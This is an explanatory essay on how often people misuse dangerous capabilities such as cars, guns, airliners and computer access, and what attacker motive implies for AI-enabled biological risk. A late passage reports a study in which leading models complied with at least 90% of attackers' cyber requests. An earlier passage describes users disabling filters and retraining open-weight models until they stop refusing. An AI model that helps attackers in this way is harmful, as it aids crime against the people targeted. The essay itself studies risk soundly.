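# Why dangerous capabilities are rarely misused, and what attacker motive means for AI-enabled biological risk

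## What is a misuse rate, and what determines it?

A dangerous capability is the ability to cause serious harm to many people, whether through skill, tools or a position of trust. Such capabilities are common. Hundreds of millions of people could drive a car into a crowd, many own guns, airline pilots could crash a full aircraft on any working day, and some microbiologists handle organisms that cause disease. Almost none of these people ever use their capability to kill anyone. A misuse rate is the number of attempts, or of completed attacks, per million person-years among those who have the capability. One person-year is one person having the capability for one year.

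When a possible harm is rare, either few people want to cause it or few people can. Lack of ability doesn't explain why attacks with cars are rare, since most adults in rich countries can drive. For biological weapons, either explanation could apply, and people who study the subject disagree about how much weight each deserves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes bioterrorism as historically "extremely rare". Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with laboratory practitioners, gives reasons including that biological weapons are hard to make and that few attackers have cause to want them because they are bad weapons. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attacks have been rare mostly because of the limits of technology, and that large numbers of people and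 groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

This disagreement matters because artificial intelligence (AI) may make the technology easier to use without changing what people want. Removing the difficulty would be very dangerous if misuse is rare mostly because it is hard, but the danger would grow far more slowly if misuse is rare mostly because few people want to do it.

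### What an attack requires

Motive here means a wish to cause a given harm that is strong enough to make someone start work on it. Anger and fantasy do not count until they lead to work. Access is everything else the attack requires: knowledge, skill, money, materials and freedom from interference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides an attacker's means more finely, into technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Unlike the others, time horizon depends on motive as well as means. It is close to perseverance, which is how long a motivated person keeps working before giving up or choosing another method.

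An attempt is real work towards an attack, whether or not it succeeds. For attacks meant to start an epidemic, the work must amount to at least one month of effort, the threshold in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). An attempt succeeds if the attacker carries out the attack as planned, regardless of how many people it kills.

An attack requires both access and motive. An ordinary driver has access but no motive, and an extremist without laboratory skills lacks access. Defence analysts have long expressed this as a product, threat = capability × intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on how states perceive threats from one another. Singer argued that the perceived threat falls to zero if either factor does.

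In practice both factors are usually small but not zero, and they affect each other. Righetti observes that someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Easier access can therefore increase the number of people who start work without making anyone more hateful. Harder access can reduce that number, or it can cause displacement, in which an attacker switches to another method or target. Righetti notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to produce biological agents before it gave up and made sarin, a nerve gas.

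### The basic formula

These conditions combine into a short calculation:

*expected attacks per year = people with the capability × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

"Expected" means the long-run average, and "attacks" here means successful ones. Without the last factor the formula gives attempts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people can carry out a certain attack and that they attempt it at a rate of one per million people-years. The group takes a century to accumulate a million people-years, so it makes one attempt a century on average. If a million people have the capability and the rate stays the same, they make one attempt a year, which is a hundred times as many even though nobody has become more malicious. If one attempt in ten succeeds, successful attacks go from one every thousand years to one every ten years.

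The same numbers show why a record with no attempts is weak evidence of a low rate. If attempts occur independently, the group of 10,000 has about a 74% chance of going thirty years without one. If its true rate were ten times higher, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. In a population of a million, that higher rate would mean ten attempts a year. Researchers with a short or empty record therefore look for a reference class, a set of comparable past events from which they can estimate the rate of something that has seldom or never happened.

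Populations aren't uniform, so a better calculation splits people into groups, gives each group its own misuse rate and chance of success, and adds up the results. Righetti does this by level of education, in a six-factor model of epidemic attacks. It is not obvious in advance which group contributes most. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treat a biological attack as a chain of steps and ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater risk. They assume that power follows a power law, with a handful of very capable actors and a great many weak ones, and find that if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would still probably be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the greater risk.

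Suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step and a weak actor has a 30% chance, and that there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one, all equally inclined to try. If an attack takes five steps, a strong actor is 243 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so strong actors account for most successes despite being outnumbered. If it takes two steps, a strong actor is only 9 times as likely to succeed, and weak actors account for more than nine in ten successes. A tool that removes steps would therefore change who the successful attackers are as well as how many there are.

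### Rate, count and harm

People often confuse the misuse rate per capable person with the number of attacks, and both with the expected harm. The rate can fall while the number of attacks rises. Suppose the 10,000 capable people from the earlier example make one attempt per million people-years, and a new tool gives the same capability to 990,000 others who are only a tenth as likely to try. The average rate falls ninefold, from 1 to about 0.11 per million people-years, but attempts become eleven times more frequent, going from one a century to one every nine years. The public is affected by the number of attacks, but the rate is still useful as evidence about motive and for forecasting the number of attacks when the number of capable people changes.

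Expected harm is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the average harm each one does. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security consistently define terrorism risk this way, as expected annual consequences. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that they mostly use a similar definition, treating terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Roughly, threat corresponds to the number of attempts, vulnerability to the chance that one succeeds, and consequence to the harm that follows.

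A very low misuse rate can still matter if each attack could kill many people. Suppose one kind of attack happens a hundred times a year and kills ten people each time, while another happens once in a thousand years and kills five million. The common kind causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and the rare kind 5,000. Righetti's estimate of the present risk, before AI systems give substantial extra help, also combines a low probability with a high death toll. He puts the chance that a lone actor (one person, or a group of at most five, acting without direction from an organisation or state) causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year, or about once in 670 years. He allows for death tolls from 100,000 to 10 million, so this comes to about 2,000 expected deaths a year. His range for the annual probability is 0.02% to 1.4%, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain.

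Although this is an average, the true number of deaths would be zero in almost every year, and no one can check a once-in-670-years estimate against experience. Expected harm is also the same for 2,000 deaths every year as for two million deaths once in a thousand years, though a society could reasonably fear the second more. Willis and colleagues asked for risk estimates that account for uncertainty and for differences in what citizens value, which a single average cannot do.

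### Choosing the numerator and the denominator

A misuse rate is a fraction, and both its numerator and its denominator depend on what one chooses to count. Suppose that ten pilots each deliberately crash an aircraft over ten years in a country where a million people hold a pilot's licence, 200,000 of them fly regularly and 50,000 fly large passenger jets. The rate per million person-years is 1 if one divides by all licence holders, 5 if by regular pilots and 20 if by passenger-jet pilots. The last figure makes sense only if all ten flew passenger jets.

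The denominator should contain the people who could have carried out the attacks in the numerator. Counting gun owners is adequate for some purposes, but people other than the owner can also reach a gun kept in a family home. Where training is the main obstacle, the denominator should be trained people. A rate from one population does not necessarily apply to another. Righetti counts only people who could afford the equipment, and notes that a younger or wealthier group may be more or less inclined to attack than the general population.

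The numerator is harder to define. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Only 15 were completely successful, and ten more had some element of success. A rate based on plots is therefore about eight times as high as one based on complete successes. A plot counts as successful if the perpetrators did what they had physically planned to do, however many people died. A rate based on deaths would therefore differ from both.

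Even counts of plots can be misleading. Twelve of the plots that came to light when the perpetrators first communicated their intent were not stopped until the final stage, and in most of these an undercover officer supplied an inert weapon. Some of the suspects might not have got that far alone, and START acknowledges the criticism about entrapment. Lone wolves made up only 14% of the plots, but nearly two thirds of the confirmed or possible lone wolves had some success, so their share of attacks is larger than their share of plots. Part of the difference may arise because a lone plotter who loses interest and tells nobody never enters the data.

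The same consortium uses a much narrower rule for its worldwide database. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) includes an event only if the attackers were already "out the door" on their way to carry it out. Failed attacks count from that point on, but planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies do not. Someone who spent six months trying to make a biological weapon and then gave up has made an attempt in the sense defined above, but would be missing from the database. The totals also depend on how incidents are counted and how data are collected. Four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city count as four incidents, and START attributes part of a steep rise in recorded attacks in 2012 to more efficient data collection.

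These choices can change conclusions as well as totals. Political scientists usually count executed attacks, which leaves out foiled plots. In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) analyze jihadism in Europe and conclude that this omission can change the results of common research designs. They use the term "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to derail because of police intervention or other factors.

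When attempts are secret, uncertainty about how many occur can outweigh every other uncertainty in the misuse rate. Righetti finds about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told him that the true figure was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Outsiders can't tell which figure is right, partly because state and local agencies don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves.

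### Biological agents, language models and safeguards

Biological agents differ greatly in how much harm one successful attack could do. A toxin, such as ricin, is a poison produced by a living thing, and it does not multiply. The bacterium that causes anthrax multiplies inside a victim but does not usually spread between people. With either, the number of casualties is limited by how much the attacker releases and how many people it reaches. A transmissible pathogen, such as the influenza or smallpox virus, spreads from its first victims to others, so the eventual number of casualties may not depend on the size of the release.

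An epidemic attack is the deliberate release of a transmissible pathogen to cause an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu meet that definition of an epidemic, but the anthrax letters of 2001 do not. The few terrorists publicly known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder concentrated on agents that could not cause an epidemic, and broader statistics often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN). Neither the known cases nor the broader statistics therefore directly measure the rate of epidemic attacks, which matters for the numerator of the misuse rate.

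Much of the concern about AI and biology centres on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, explain procedures and write software. Biological design tools are more specialised programs that work on biological data such as genetic sequences. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the boundary between the two is blurring. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to ask AI agents their questions, and the agents to run a range of specialised tools for them.

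The relevant measure of AI's contribution is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI rather than other available tools. AI gives little uplift when it repeats what a textbook explains well, but it could give a great deal by helping someone acquire tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Transformer adds that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Uplift to an expert mainly improves the odds of an attempt the expert could have made anyway, while uplift to a novice can add a person to the first factor of the formula, and there are far more novices than experts.

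AI companies try to limit such help with safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, close accounts and reserve some functions for verified users. All of these safeguards except the training require the company to keep control of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone can download and run a copy. Zhang explains that users can then disable the filters and retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and that the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap persists, safeguards on closed models can delay wide access to a given level of capability, but they can't prevent it unless developers of open-weight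 models also limit what they release.

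## How often do people misuse dangerous things that are within easy reach?

Cars, guns and airliners, unlike biological weapons, are already accessible to many people, so how often people misuse them depends mainly on how many want to.

Ordinary homicide is a useful yardstick. Righetti puts it at 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year in the United States, or 50 to 80 per million person-years. He also collected counts of rarer kinds of violence to help judge how many people might try to start an epidemic. Jenkins and Butterworth keep a database of attacks in which a driver deliberately hits members of the public, and the table below combines Righetti's counts with one from their *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025).

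| Act | Events | People | Period | Rate per million person-years | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide, US | 5 to 8 per 100,000 a year | All residents | Typical year | 50 to 80 | Righetti |
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots, worldwide | 6 attempts | 333,000 airline pilots | 1970–2024 | 0.33 | Righetti |
| Serial murder, US, at its peak | 768 killers | 250 million adults | 1980s | 0.3 | Righetti |
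| Serial murder, US, recent | 117 killers | 250 million adults | 2010s | 0.05 | Righetti |
| Mass shootings, US, all | 845 | 250 million adults | 1976–2018 | 0.08 | Righetti |
| Mass shootings, US, in public | 158 | 250 million adults | 1976–2018 | 0.015 | Righetti |
| Vehicle attacks on the public, US | 85 | 250 million adults | January 2013 – July 2025 | 0.027 | Jenkins and Butterworth |
| Plots to kill the US president | 32 | 175 million adults | 1945–2024 | 0.0023 | Righetti |

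Homicide is about 150 times as common as the most frequent of the rarer acts and more than 20,000 times as common as plots against the president.

These rates use the number of American adults in place of the number of drivers or gun owners. This makes little difference for vehicles, since most American adults drive, but it matters more for shootings. If a third of adults own a gun, and all the attackers owned theirs, the rate of public mass shootings is about 0.044 per million gun-owner years instead of 0.015. Righetti's figure of 250 million adults is also too high for the 1970s and 1980s, so the rates that cover those decades are somewhat too low.

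### Plots against US presidents, worked through

Righetti takes his 32 plots from a Wikipedia list and counts from the end of the Second World War. The adult population of the United States has grown since then from about 100 million to 250 million, and he uses the midpoint, 175 million. Over 79 years, that makes roughly 13.8 billion person-years, or one plot for every 430 million, which he rounds to 400 million. The main text of his report mistakenly gives the rate as 32 per 400 million person-years, about thirty times the rate calculated in his appendix.

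Dividing by all adults assumes that any adult could start such a plot. If only gun owners could, and they are a third of adults, the rate triples to about one per 140 million person-years. If we counted only the people likely to come within range of a president in a given year, and they were one adult in a thousand, the 32 plots would come to 2.3 per million person-years, seven times the rate for airline pilots.

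That last figure would be a mistake, though, because a plot can get onto the list without the plotter coming near the president. Some plotters would then be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator. The narrow denominator suits successful attacks better. Only two of the plots injured their target, which gives about 0.14 per million person-years for the same small group.

There is also only one president at a time, so the 32 plots average one every two and a half years, which is the rate that matters to the Secret Service.

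### Vehicle attacks

Cars have killed pedestrians since 1896 in Europe and 1899 in the Americas. Almost all of these deaths were accidents, according to *When a vehicle becomes a weapon*, a medical study of deliberate attacks in Israel. The earliest deliberate vehicle attack on the public that Jenkins and Butterworth have found took place in 1964, although millions of people could have carried one out decades earlier. The first vehicle attack in Israel was in 1987, when a driver ran into a group of soldiers.

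Such attacks remained very rare for a long time. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute, a 2018 version of Jenkins and Butterworth's database recorded 16 attacks from 1973 to 2007 and 62 from 2008 to April 2018, 30 of them in the last sixteen months. The frequency had risen from one attack every two years to nearly two a month.

The 2025 version covers more attacks and shows a similar rise. It lists 185 attacks since 1964 in economically advanced countries, meaning members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) other than Turkey and Colombia. Of these, 156 happened after the start of 2013 and 29 in the previous 49 years, so the average rose from about 0.6 a year to more than 12.

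Better record-keeping probably explains part of the rise. Between May 2018 and November 2019, the number of attacks that Jenkins and Butterworth analyzed grew from 78 to 184. At around twenty a year, new attacks would account for only about thirty of the 106 added, so the rest must have come from wider searches or broader rules for which attacks to include. Old attacks that killed nobody are the easiest to miss. But record-keeping could explain the whole rise only if the researchers had missed about nineteen in every twenty of the earlier attacks. Newspapers are also unlikely to have overlooked anything like the attack in Nice in July 2016, in which a truck driver killed 86 people.

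Cars did not become noticeably easier to get in the 2010s. But jihadists have urged their followers to attack with vehicles since 2010, as Jenkins and Butterworth wrote in an earlier study, and both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) took up the idea. The propaganda gave people a reason to choose a car as a weapon. It did not improve their access, even if access includes knowledge, because everyone already knew that a car can kill.

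But most of the attackers were not jihadists. In 77% of the attacks in advanced countries since 1964, the driver's motive was unknown or the driver appeared mentally disturbed, though these attacks caused only 37% of the deaths. In the deadliest attack of late 2024, a man angry about his divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a stadium in Guangdong, China. Jenkins and Butterworth find that attacks come in clusters and think that one incident inspires another. This could be how the method spread to people with no interest in jihad. Some of these drivers might otherwise have used a knife or a gun, so vehicle attacks can become more common even if no more people want to kill strangers.

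Rates also differ greatly between places where cars are common. Israel and the Palestinian Territories had 70 vehicle attacks between 2013 and July 2025, and the United States had 85. With less than a twentieth of the US population, they had a rate per person at least sixteen times as high. A few of the 70 were attacks on soldiers or police, which Jenkins and Butterworth don't count for other countries, but removing them would barely change the comparison. Cars are no easier to get in Israel and the Palestinian Territories than in America, so the obvious difference is the conflict.

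Even at the height of the wave of vehicle attacks, few drivers carried one out. Jenkins and Butterworth call a vehicle the weapon most available to most people in developed countries, and they ask why there aren't more attacks. They compare vehicle attacks with aircraft hijackings. There were 303 hijackings between 1968 and 1972, although boarding an airliner took more trouble than getting into a car. None of the 225 hijackers of 1968 and 1969 died, and many won asylum or early release, while about 27% of vehicle attackers die and the survivors can expect long prison sentences.

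The risk of death may well deter some people from vehicle attacks, but it is a less convincing explanation for why so few people who are suicidal or want to be martyrs carry them out. Hijackers could get something that many people want, such as a ransom or passage to another country, as can most criminals who attack computers. A driver who kills strangers gets neither money nor escape. A simpler explanation for the low number of vehicle attacks is that very few people want what such an attack achieves.

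### Pilots who crash airliners

*Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi et al., 2016) reviewed medical papers, accident databases and news reports up to April 2015. It excluded terrorism, including the attacks of September 2001. It found 13 murder-suicides or attempts by pilots, six of them by pilots of passenger airliners, and 65 suicides in which the pilot died alone, which is five in six of the total.

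Righetti also counts six attempts by airline pilots between 1970 and 2024. He applies a recent estimate of 333,000 airline pilots to the whole period, which gives a rate of 0.33 per million person-years. There were fewer pilots in the 1970s, so the true rate is higher. If the average number of pilots had been half as large, the rate would be about 0.66.

The number of cases is uncertain too. Kenedi and colleagues call the known cases a lower limit, because American investigators seem to rule a crash a suicide only when the evidence is indisputable. In a British series that also counted probable cases, less than a third were definite. Those cases mostly involved private aircraft. Investigators look much harder at airliner crashes, so the undercount for airliners is probably smaller.

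Several airliner cases remain open. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard. Some investigators suspect the captain, but nobody has established a motive, according to ynetnews' *From MH370 to Germanwings* (2026). A China Eastern jet crashed in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. Flight data that American investigators released in May 2026 suggest that someone cut the fuel to both engines and that there was a struggle in the cockpit, according to WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026). China has not published its final report. If both losses were deliberate, the count rises from six to eight and the rate to 0.44. In an early account on 30 September 2026, ynetnews reported suspicions that a flyDubai pilot had stabbed his colleague and tried to seize the aircraft.

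Five of the six airliner cases in Kenedi's review happened once the pilot was alone in the cockpit. In the sixth, on a Japan Air flight in 1982, crew members wrestled the controls away from the pilot. Twenty-four people died and 147 survived. A pilot therefore doesn't have unchecked access to the controls while a colleague is in the next seat. Dividing the attempts by only the time pilots spend alone would give a far higher rate, but it would exaggerate the danger of any particular hour alone, because a pilot who intends to crash can wait for the other one to leave.

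### Killings by health workers and by poison

Nurses and doctors have lethal drugs at hand and patients who often can't resist. Almost everyone can get poison, since many medicines and household products can kill. But a count of convictions for murders by medical staff or for poisonings would be less complete than the count of airliner crashes. Investigators examine every crash, whereas the death of a sick patient seldom arouses suspicion, and a poisoning can pass for illness unless someone orders the right test. The English family doctor Harold Shipman killed patients for more than twenty years before police arrested him in 1998.

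A rate based on convictions would depend heavily on how well the authorities detect the crimes, and the true rate could be several times higher. The denominator is also hard to define, because not every health worker handles dangerous drugs or works unobserved. Most poisoners target one particular person, so the rate of homicide by poison would be weak evidence of how many people want to kill many strangers.

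The same problem applies, less severely, to serial murder in general. The number of known American serial killers fell by more than 80%, from 768 in the 1980s to 117 in the early 2010s, although killing someone did not become physically harder. Righetti notes that the data seem to include only killers the authorities caught and identified. Some recent ones may be missing because nobody has linked their crimes yet, and better forensic methods may have stopped others after a single murder.

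### Harm, effort and screening

Killing several people is much rarer than killing one. American mass shootings of all kinds are about 600 to 1,000 times rarer than homicides, and those in public places are five times rarer still. But rates don't keep falling as the number of deaths rises. A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner can expect to kill everyone aboard, yet the rate among pilots is more than twenty times the rate for public mass shootings.

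The counts also can't show how much harm an attacker intended. The 85 American vehicle attacks killed 56 people, 14 of them in an attack in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. Some of the other drivers may have hoped to kill dozens and failed, while others may have acted on impulse with no number in mind.

Vehicle attacks and public mass shootings have similar rates, and vehicle attacks were far less common before the 2010s than they are now. If effort were the main obstacle, vehicle attacks should be much more common than public mass shootings, since a driver needs no gun and hardly any preparation. Serial murder requires killing at least twice on separate occasions, yet even the lower of its two rates is above the rates for vehicle attacks and public mass shootings, though below the rate for all mass shootings. Plots against the president are the rarest act in the table and probably among the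 hardest, but Righetti points out that wanting to kill the president is also a very specific motive. The low rate could be due to either the difficulty or the motive.

The table is weak evidence about attacks that take months of work, as an epidemic attack would, because so few of the acts in it need long preparation. It could be consistent with long preparation deterring nearly everyone who would otherwise attack.

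Airline pilots have the highest rate of mass killing in the table, even though they go through more medical and psychological checks than drivers or gun owners. This doesn't show that the checks fail, because the rate might be higher without them and there is no group of unscreened airline pilots to compare. Kenedi and colleagues expect active pilots to have a lower suicide rate than the general public because of the checks. The rate of mass killing is also uncertain because it is based on only six events. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 per million person-years.

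Checks can also encourage people to hide their problems. Pilots are often reluctant to seek help because they could lose their medical certificate and their income, according to WTOP News. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* cites a survey in which 4.1% of commercial airline pilots, or 41,000 per million, had thought about self-harm or about being better off dead in the previous two weeks. By comparison, there is one murder-suicide attempt per three million pilots a year, so almost none of the pilots with such thoughts ever attack anyone. But a suicidal pilot is already at the controls and needs no further preparation, which may be why the rate of attempts is high compared with the other rates.

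### What the counts miss

For presidents, the table includes unsuccessful plots, but for vehicles and mass shootings it includes almost only attacks that happened. In the nine months to July 2025, Jenkins and Butterworth recorded 27 vehicle attacks and one plot. Police may have little chance to discover a plan that needs only a car, or people may often abandon such plans without telling anyone. If abandoned plans are common, many more people have seriously considered a vehicle attack than the rate suggests.

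The count also depends on definitions. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out attacks on people the driver knew, attacks on the government and road rage against other vehicles. They also leave out cars driven into Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020, because almost all the drivers tried to frighten the protesters rather than kill them. They examined 52 of those incidents and judged 19 clearly malicious. Including those 19 would raise the American total from 85 to 104.

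Other researchers use different definitions. In *Hostile Vehicle Attacks*, St-Pierre (2025) criticizes the lack of common terminology and data, and the habit of treating the tactic only as terrorism. *Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities in Motor Vehicle*, a study of incidents from 2000 to 2021, had to use two databases and a Wikipedia page to get the necessary information on each incident.

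Most of the figures are also American, and the United States is unusual. Righetti cites research by the criminologist Grant Duwe and colleagues that puts the American rate of mass shootings at four to six times that of the rest of the world. If the world's more than five billion adults committed vehicle attacks at the American rate, there would be at least 135 a year, but Jenkins and Butterworth's database has about 21 a year. Some of the gap must come from unreported attacks and from countries where fewer people drive.

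## Why are computer attacks so much more common?

Almost everyone with an email account receives fraud attempts. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of internet users each year. Even a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 victims per million users a year, more than a hundred times the American homicide rate.

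These are counts of victims, though, and one attacker can have thousands. Florêncio and Herley mention one spam campaign that reached 350 million people. Attackers are much harder to count than victims, so there is no good misuse rate to compare with the rates for pilots and drivers. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses an illustrative figure of two million attackers, or one for every thousand internet users. If the real number were a hundredth of that, the rate would still be 10 per million users, about thirty times the rate of attempted murder-suicide among airline pilots.

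### What makes computer crime attractive

Computer crime can be profitable, which gives a motive to people who want money but don't particularly wish anyone harm. There are far more of these people than there are people who want to kill strangers.

Computer attacks are also cheap to repeat. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people adds very little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that imitate a bank or another trusted sender. Once the attacker has the equipment, ten million emails cost hardly more than five million. Each attacker can therefore make many attempts and learn from each failure, while a pilot who crashes an airliner gets only one attempt.

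A computer criminal can reach victims on other continents, whereas a driver can hit only people who are nearby. Even a country with few criminals of its own isn't safe, because attackers anywhere in the world can reach its people. The attacker also never has to face the victim, which may make the crime easier for people who would not rob someone in the street.

Distance also makes punishment unlikely, because police can seldom arrest someone in a country that won't cooperate. A vehicle attacker is likely to end up dead or in prison, but a fraudster who fails can try again the next day. Light enforcement encourages more people to start and lets them continue for years.

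Even so, Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than gaining access. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, and its owners apparently earned $2.7 million from it. All spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Those figures are old, and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, avoids some of the difficulty because the victim sends the money.

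*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a much larger estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars, but this measures the damage to victims, not the criminals' income. Herley also warns that widely circulated loss estimates have been wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Most openings go unused

Despite these advantages, criminals leave most vulnerabilities alone. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker might be able to use, and companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of them a year. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free daily forecast of which published flaws attackers will exploit. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study of EPSS and its data, covered 237,687 published flaws. Of these, 13,807, or about 6%, showed any sign of exploitation,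 according to Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, which describes the share as steady. Roytman and Jacobs's *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (2019) reported 5.5%.

The share has changed little since. Jay Jacobs, who helped create EPSS, co-founded Empirical Security, which now trains it. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* says the June 2026 version scores more than 318,000 published flaws. Its *Empirical Foundation*, which describes a newer commercial forecast, says the company monitors more than 18,000 exploited flaws. That is about 5.7% of the number EPSS scores.

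Other counts are lower. Root Evidence (2026), a security company, examined 253,912 flaws published between January 2018 and July 2026 and found that 3,769 (1.5%) had confirmed exploitation. It counted only flaws that appear in two lists of confirmed cases, which probably explains much of the difference. Empirical Security (2026) also says in a press release that attackers ever exploit only about 1 in 40 published flaws, less than half the share its own monitoring implies. The smaller figure may describe the data the company uses to test its forecast, since it also gives 0.025, or 1 in 40, as the score of a random guess.

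The best current estimate is that attackers have exploited between 1.5% and 6% of known software flaws, depending on what counts as evidence. These figures are minimums, because a flaw counts as unexploited if nobody detects the attacks that use it. They also count a flaw once whether attackers use it against one organisation or a million. Most exploited flaws are not used widely. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of them were used against more than a tenth of organisations.

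This figure is a share of openings, whereas a misuse rate would be a share of people. A low share could mean that attackers have more openings than they need. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier, and a criminal who can still get in through an old flaw has little reason to work on a new one.

### Why weak targets escape

Ordinary users are often as vulnerable as unpatched software. Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet most of these people don't regularly lose money, as they would if attackers always found and used each person's weakest point.

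Florêncio and Herley's explanation begins with numbers. There are far more users than attackers, so most users can't each have an attacker studying them. An attacker who wants money instead tries the same method on a great many people, without knowing in advance who is careless or who has anything worth stealing. The method is worth using only if it pays on average over everyone tried:

*expected profit = chance that the bank fails to stop a theft × sum over all users of (chance of success × gain) − cost of trying them all*

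Suppose an attacker tries a million accounts, of which 1,000 are weak enough to break into, and each weak account holds $200 to steal. If the bank stops 90% of thefts, the attacker takes $20,000 on average. Whether the attack is profitable depends on how much it costs and on competition from other attackers.

| Case | Cost per account tried | Thefts the bank stops | Attackers sharing the takings | Takings | Total cost | Profit |
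|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap method | 1 cent | 90% | 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Costlier method | 5 cents | 90% | 1 | $20,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Better fraud detection | 1 cent | 96% | 1 | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
| More competition | 1 cent | 90% | 4 | $5,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

In the three losing cases, the 1,000 accounts are as weak as in the first, but a sensible attacker leaves them all alone. Someone who knew which accounts were weak could spend 5 cents on each and expect $20 back, but the only way to find them is to try every account. Careful users therefore protect careless ones by making the average attempt fail, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence.

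Their example is a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the customer's dog as its password. They suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, and that an attacker can find the dog's name automatically for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million is then open to the attack. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, each can expect a hundredth of that customer's $100, so an attacker who tries a million customers can expect to make $1.

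An attacker could do better by choosing targets well, but that is hard when good targets are rare. Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would yield a profit and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't, and doctors have had decades of data to improve the test. Wealth is a poor guide, since a rich person's money isn't necessarily easy to take.

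The model uses invented percentages, and Florêncio and Herley did not test it against testimony from criminals. It also leaves out people who attack for revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who pursue one particular victim. But it explains how a large population can be careless and mostly unharmed, and it implies that a small drop in the cost of an attack can suddenly expose many people. In the table, the attack breaks even at 2 cents per account. A drop from 5 cents to 3 would leave it unprofitable, but a drop to 1 cent would put all 1,000 weak accounts at risk at once.

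### What criminals have done with AI

AI could cause such a fall in cost. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites an analysis in which AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. It might then be worth attacking everyone in ways that were previously worthwhile only against a few rich targets.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, argue that researchers have measured what models can do but neglected to study whether criminals use them. They wrote 100 requests for help that an attacker might make and gave them to three leading models of 2024. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than capability alone would suggest, because the help saved some time but did not allow a complete novice to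 carry out an attack or an expert to reach many more victims.

They considered whether a tool cuts costs, lets attackers work on a larger scale, requires little skill and helps them get past defences. AI-written phishing emails seem to meet all four criteria, yet observed use was low. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away website names. If losing free names reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing the emails was probably not what had limited it.

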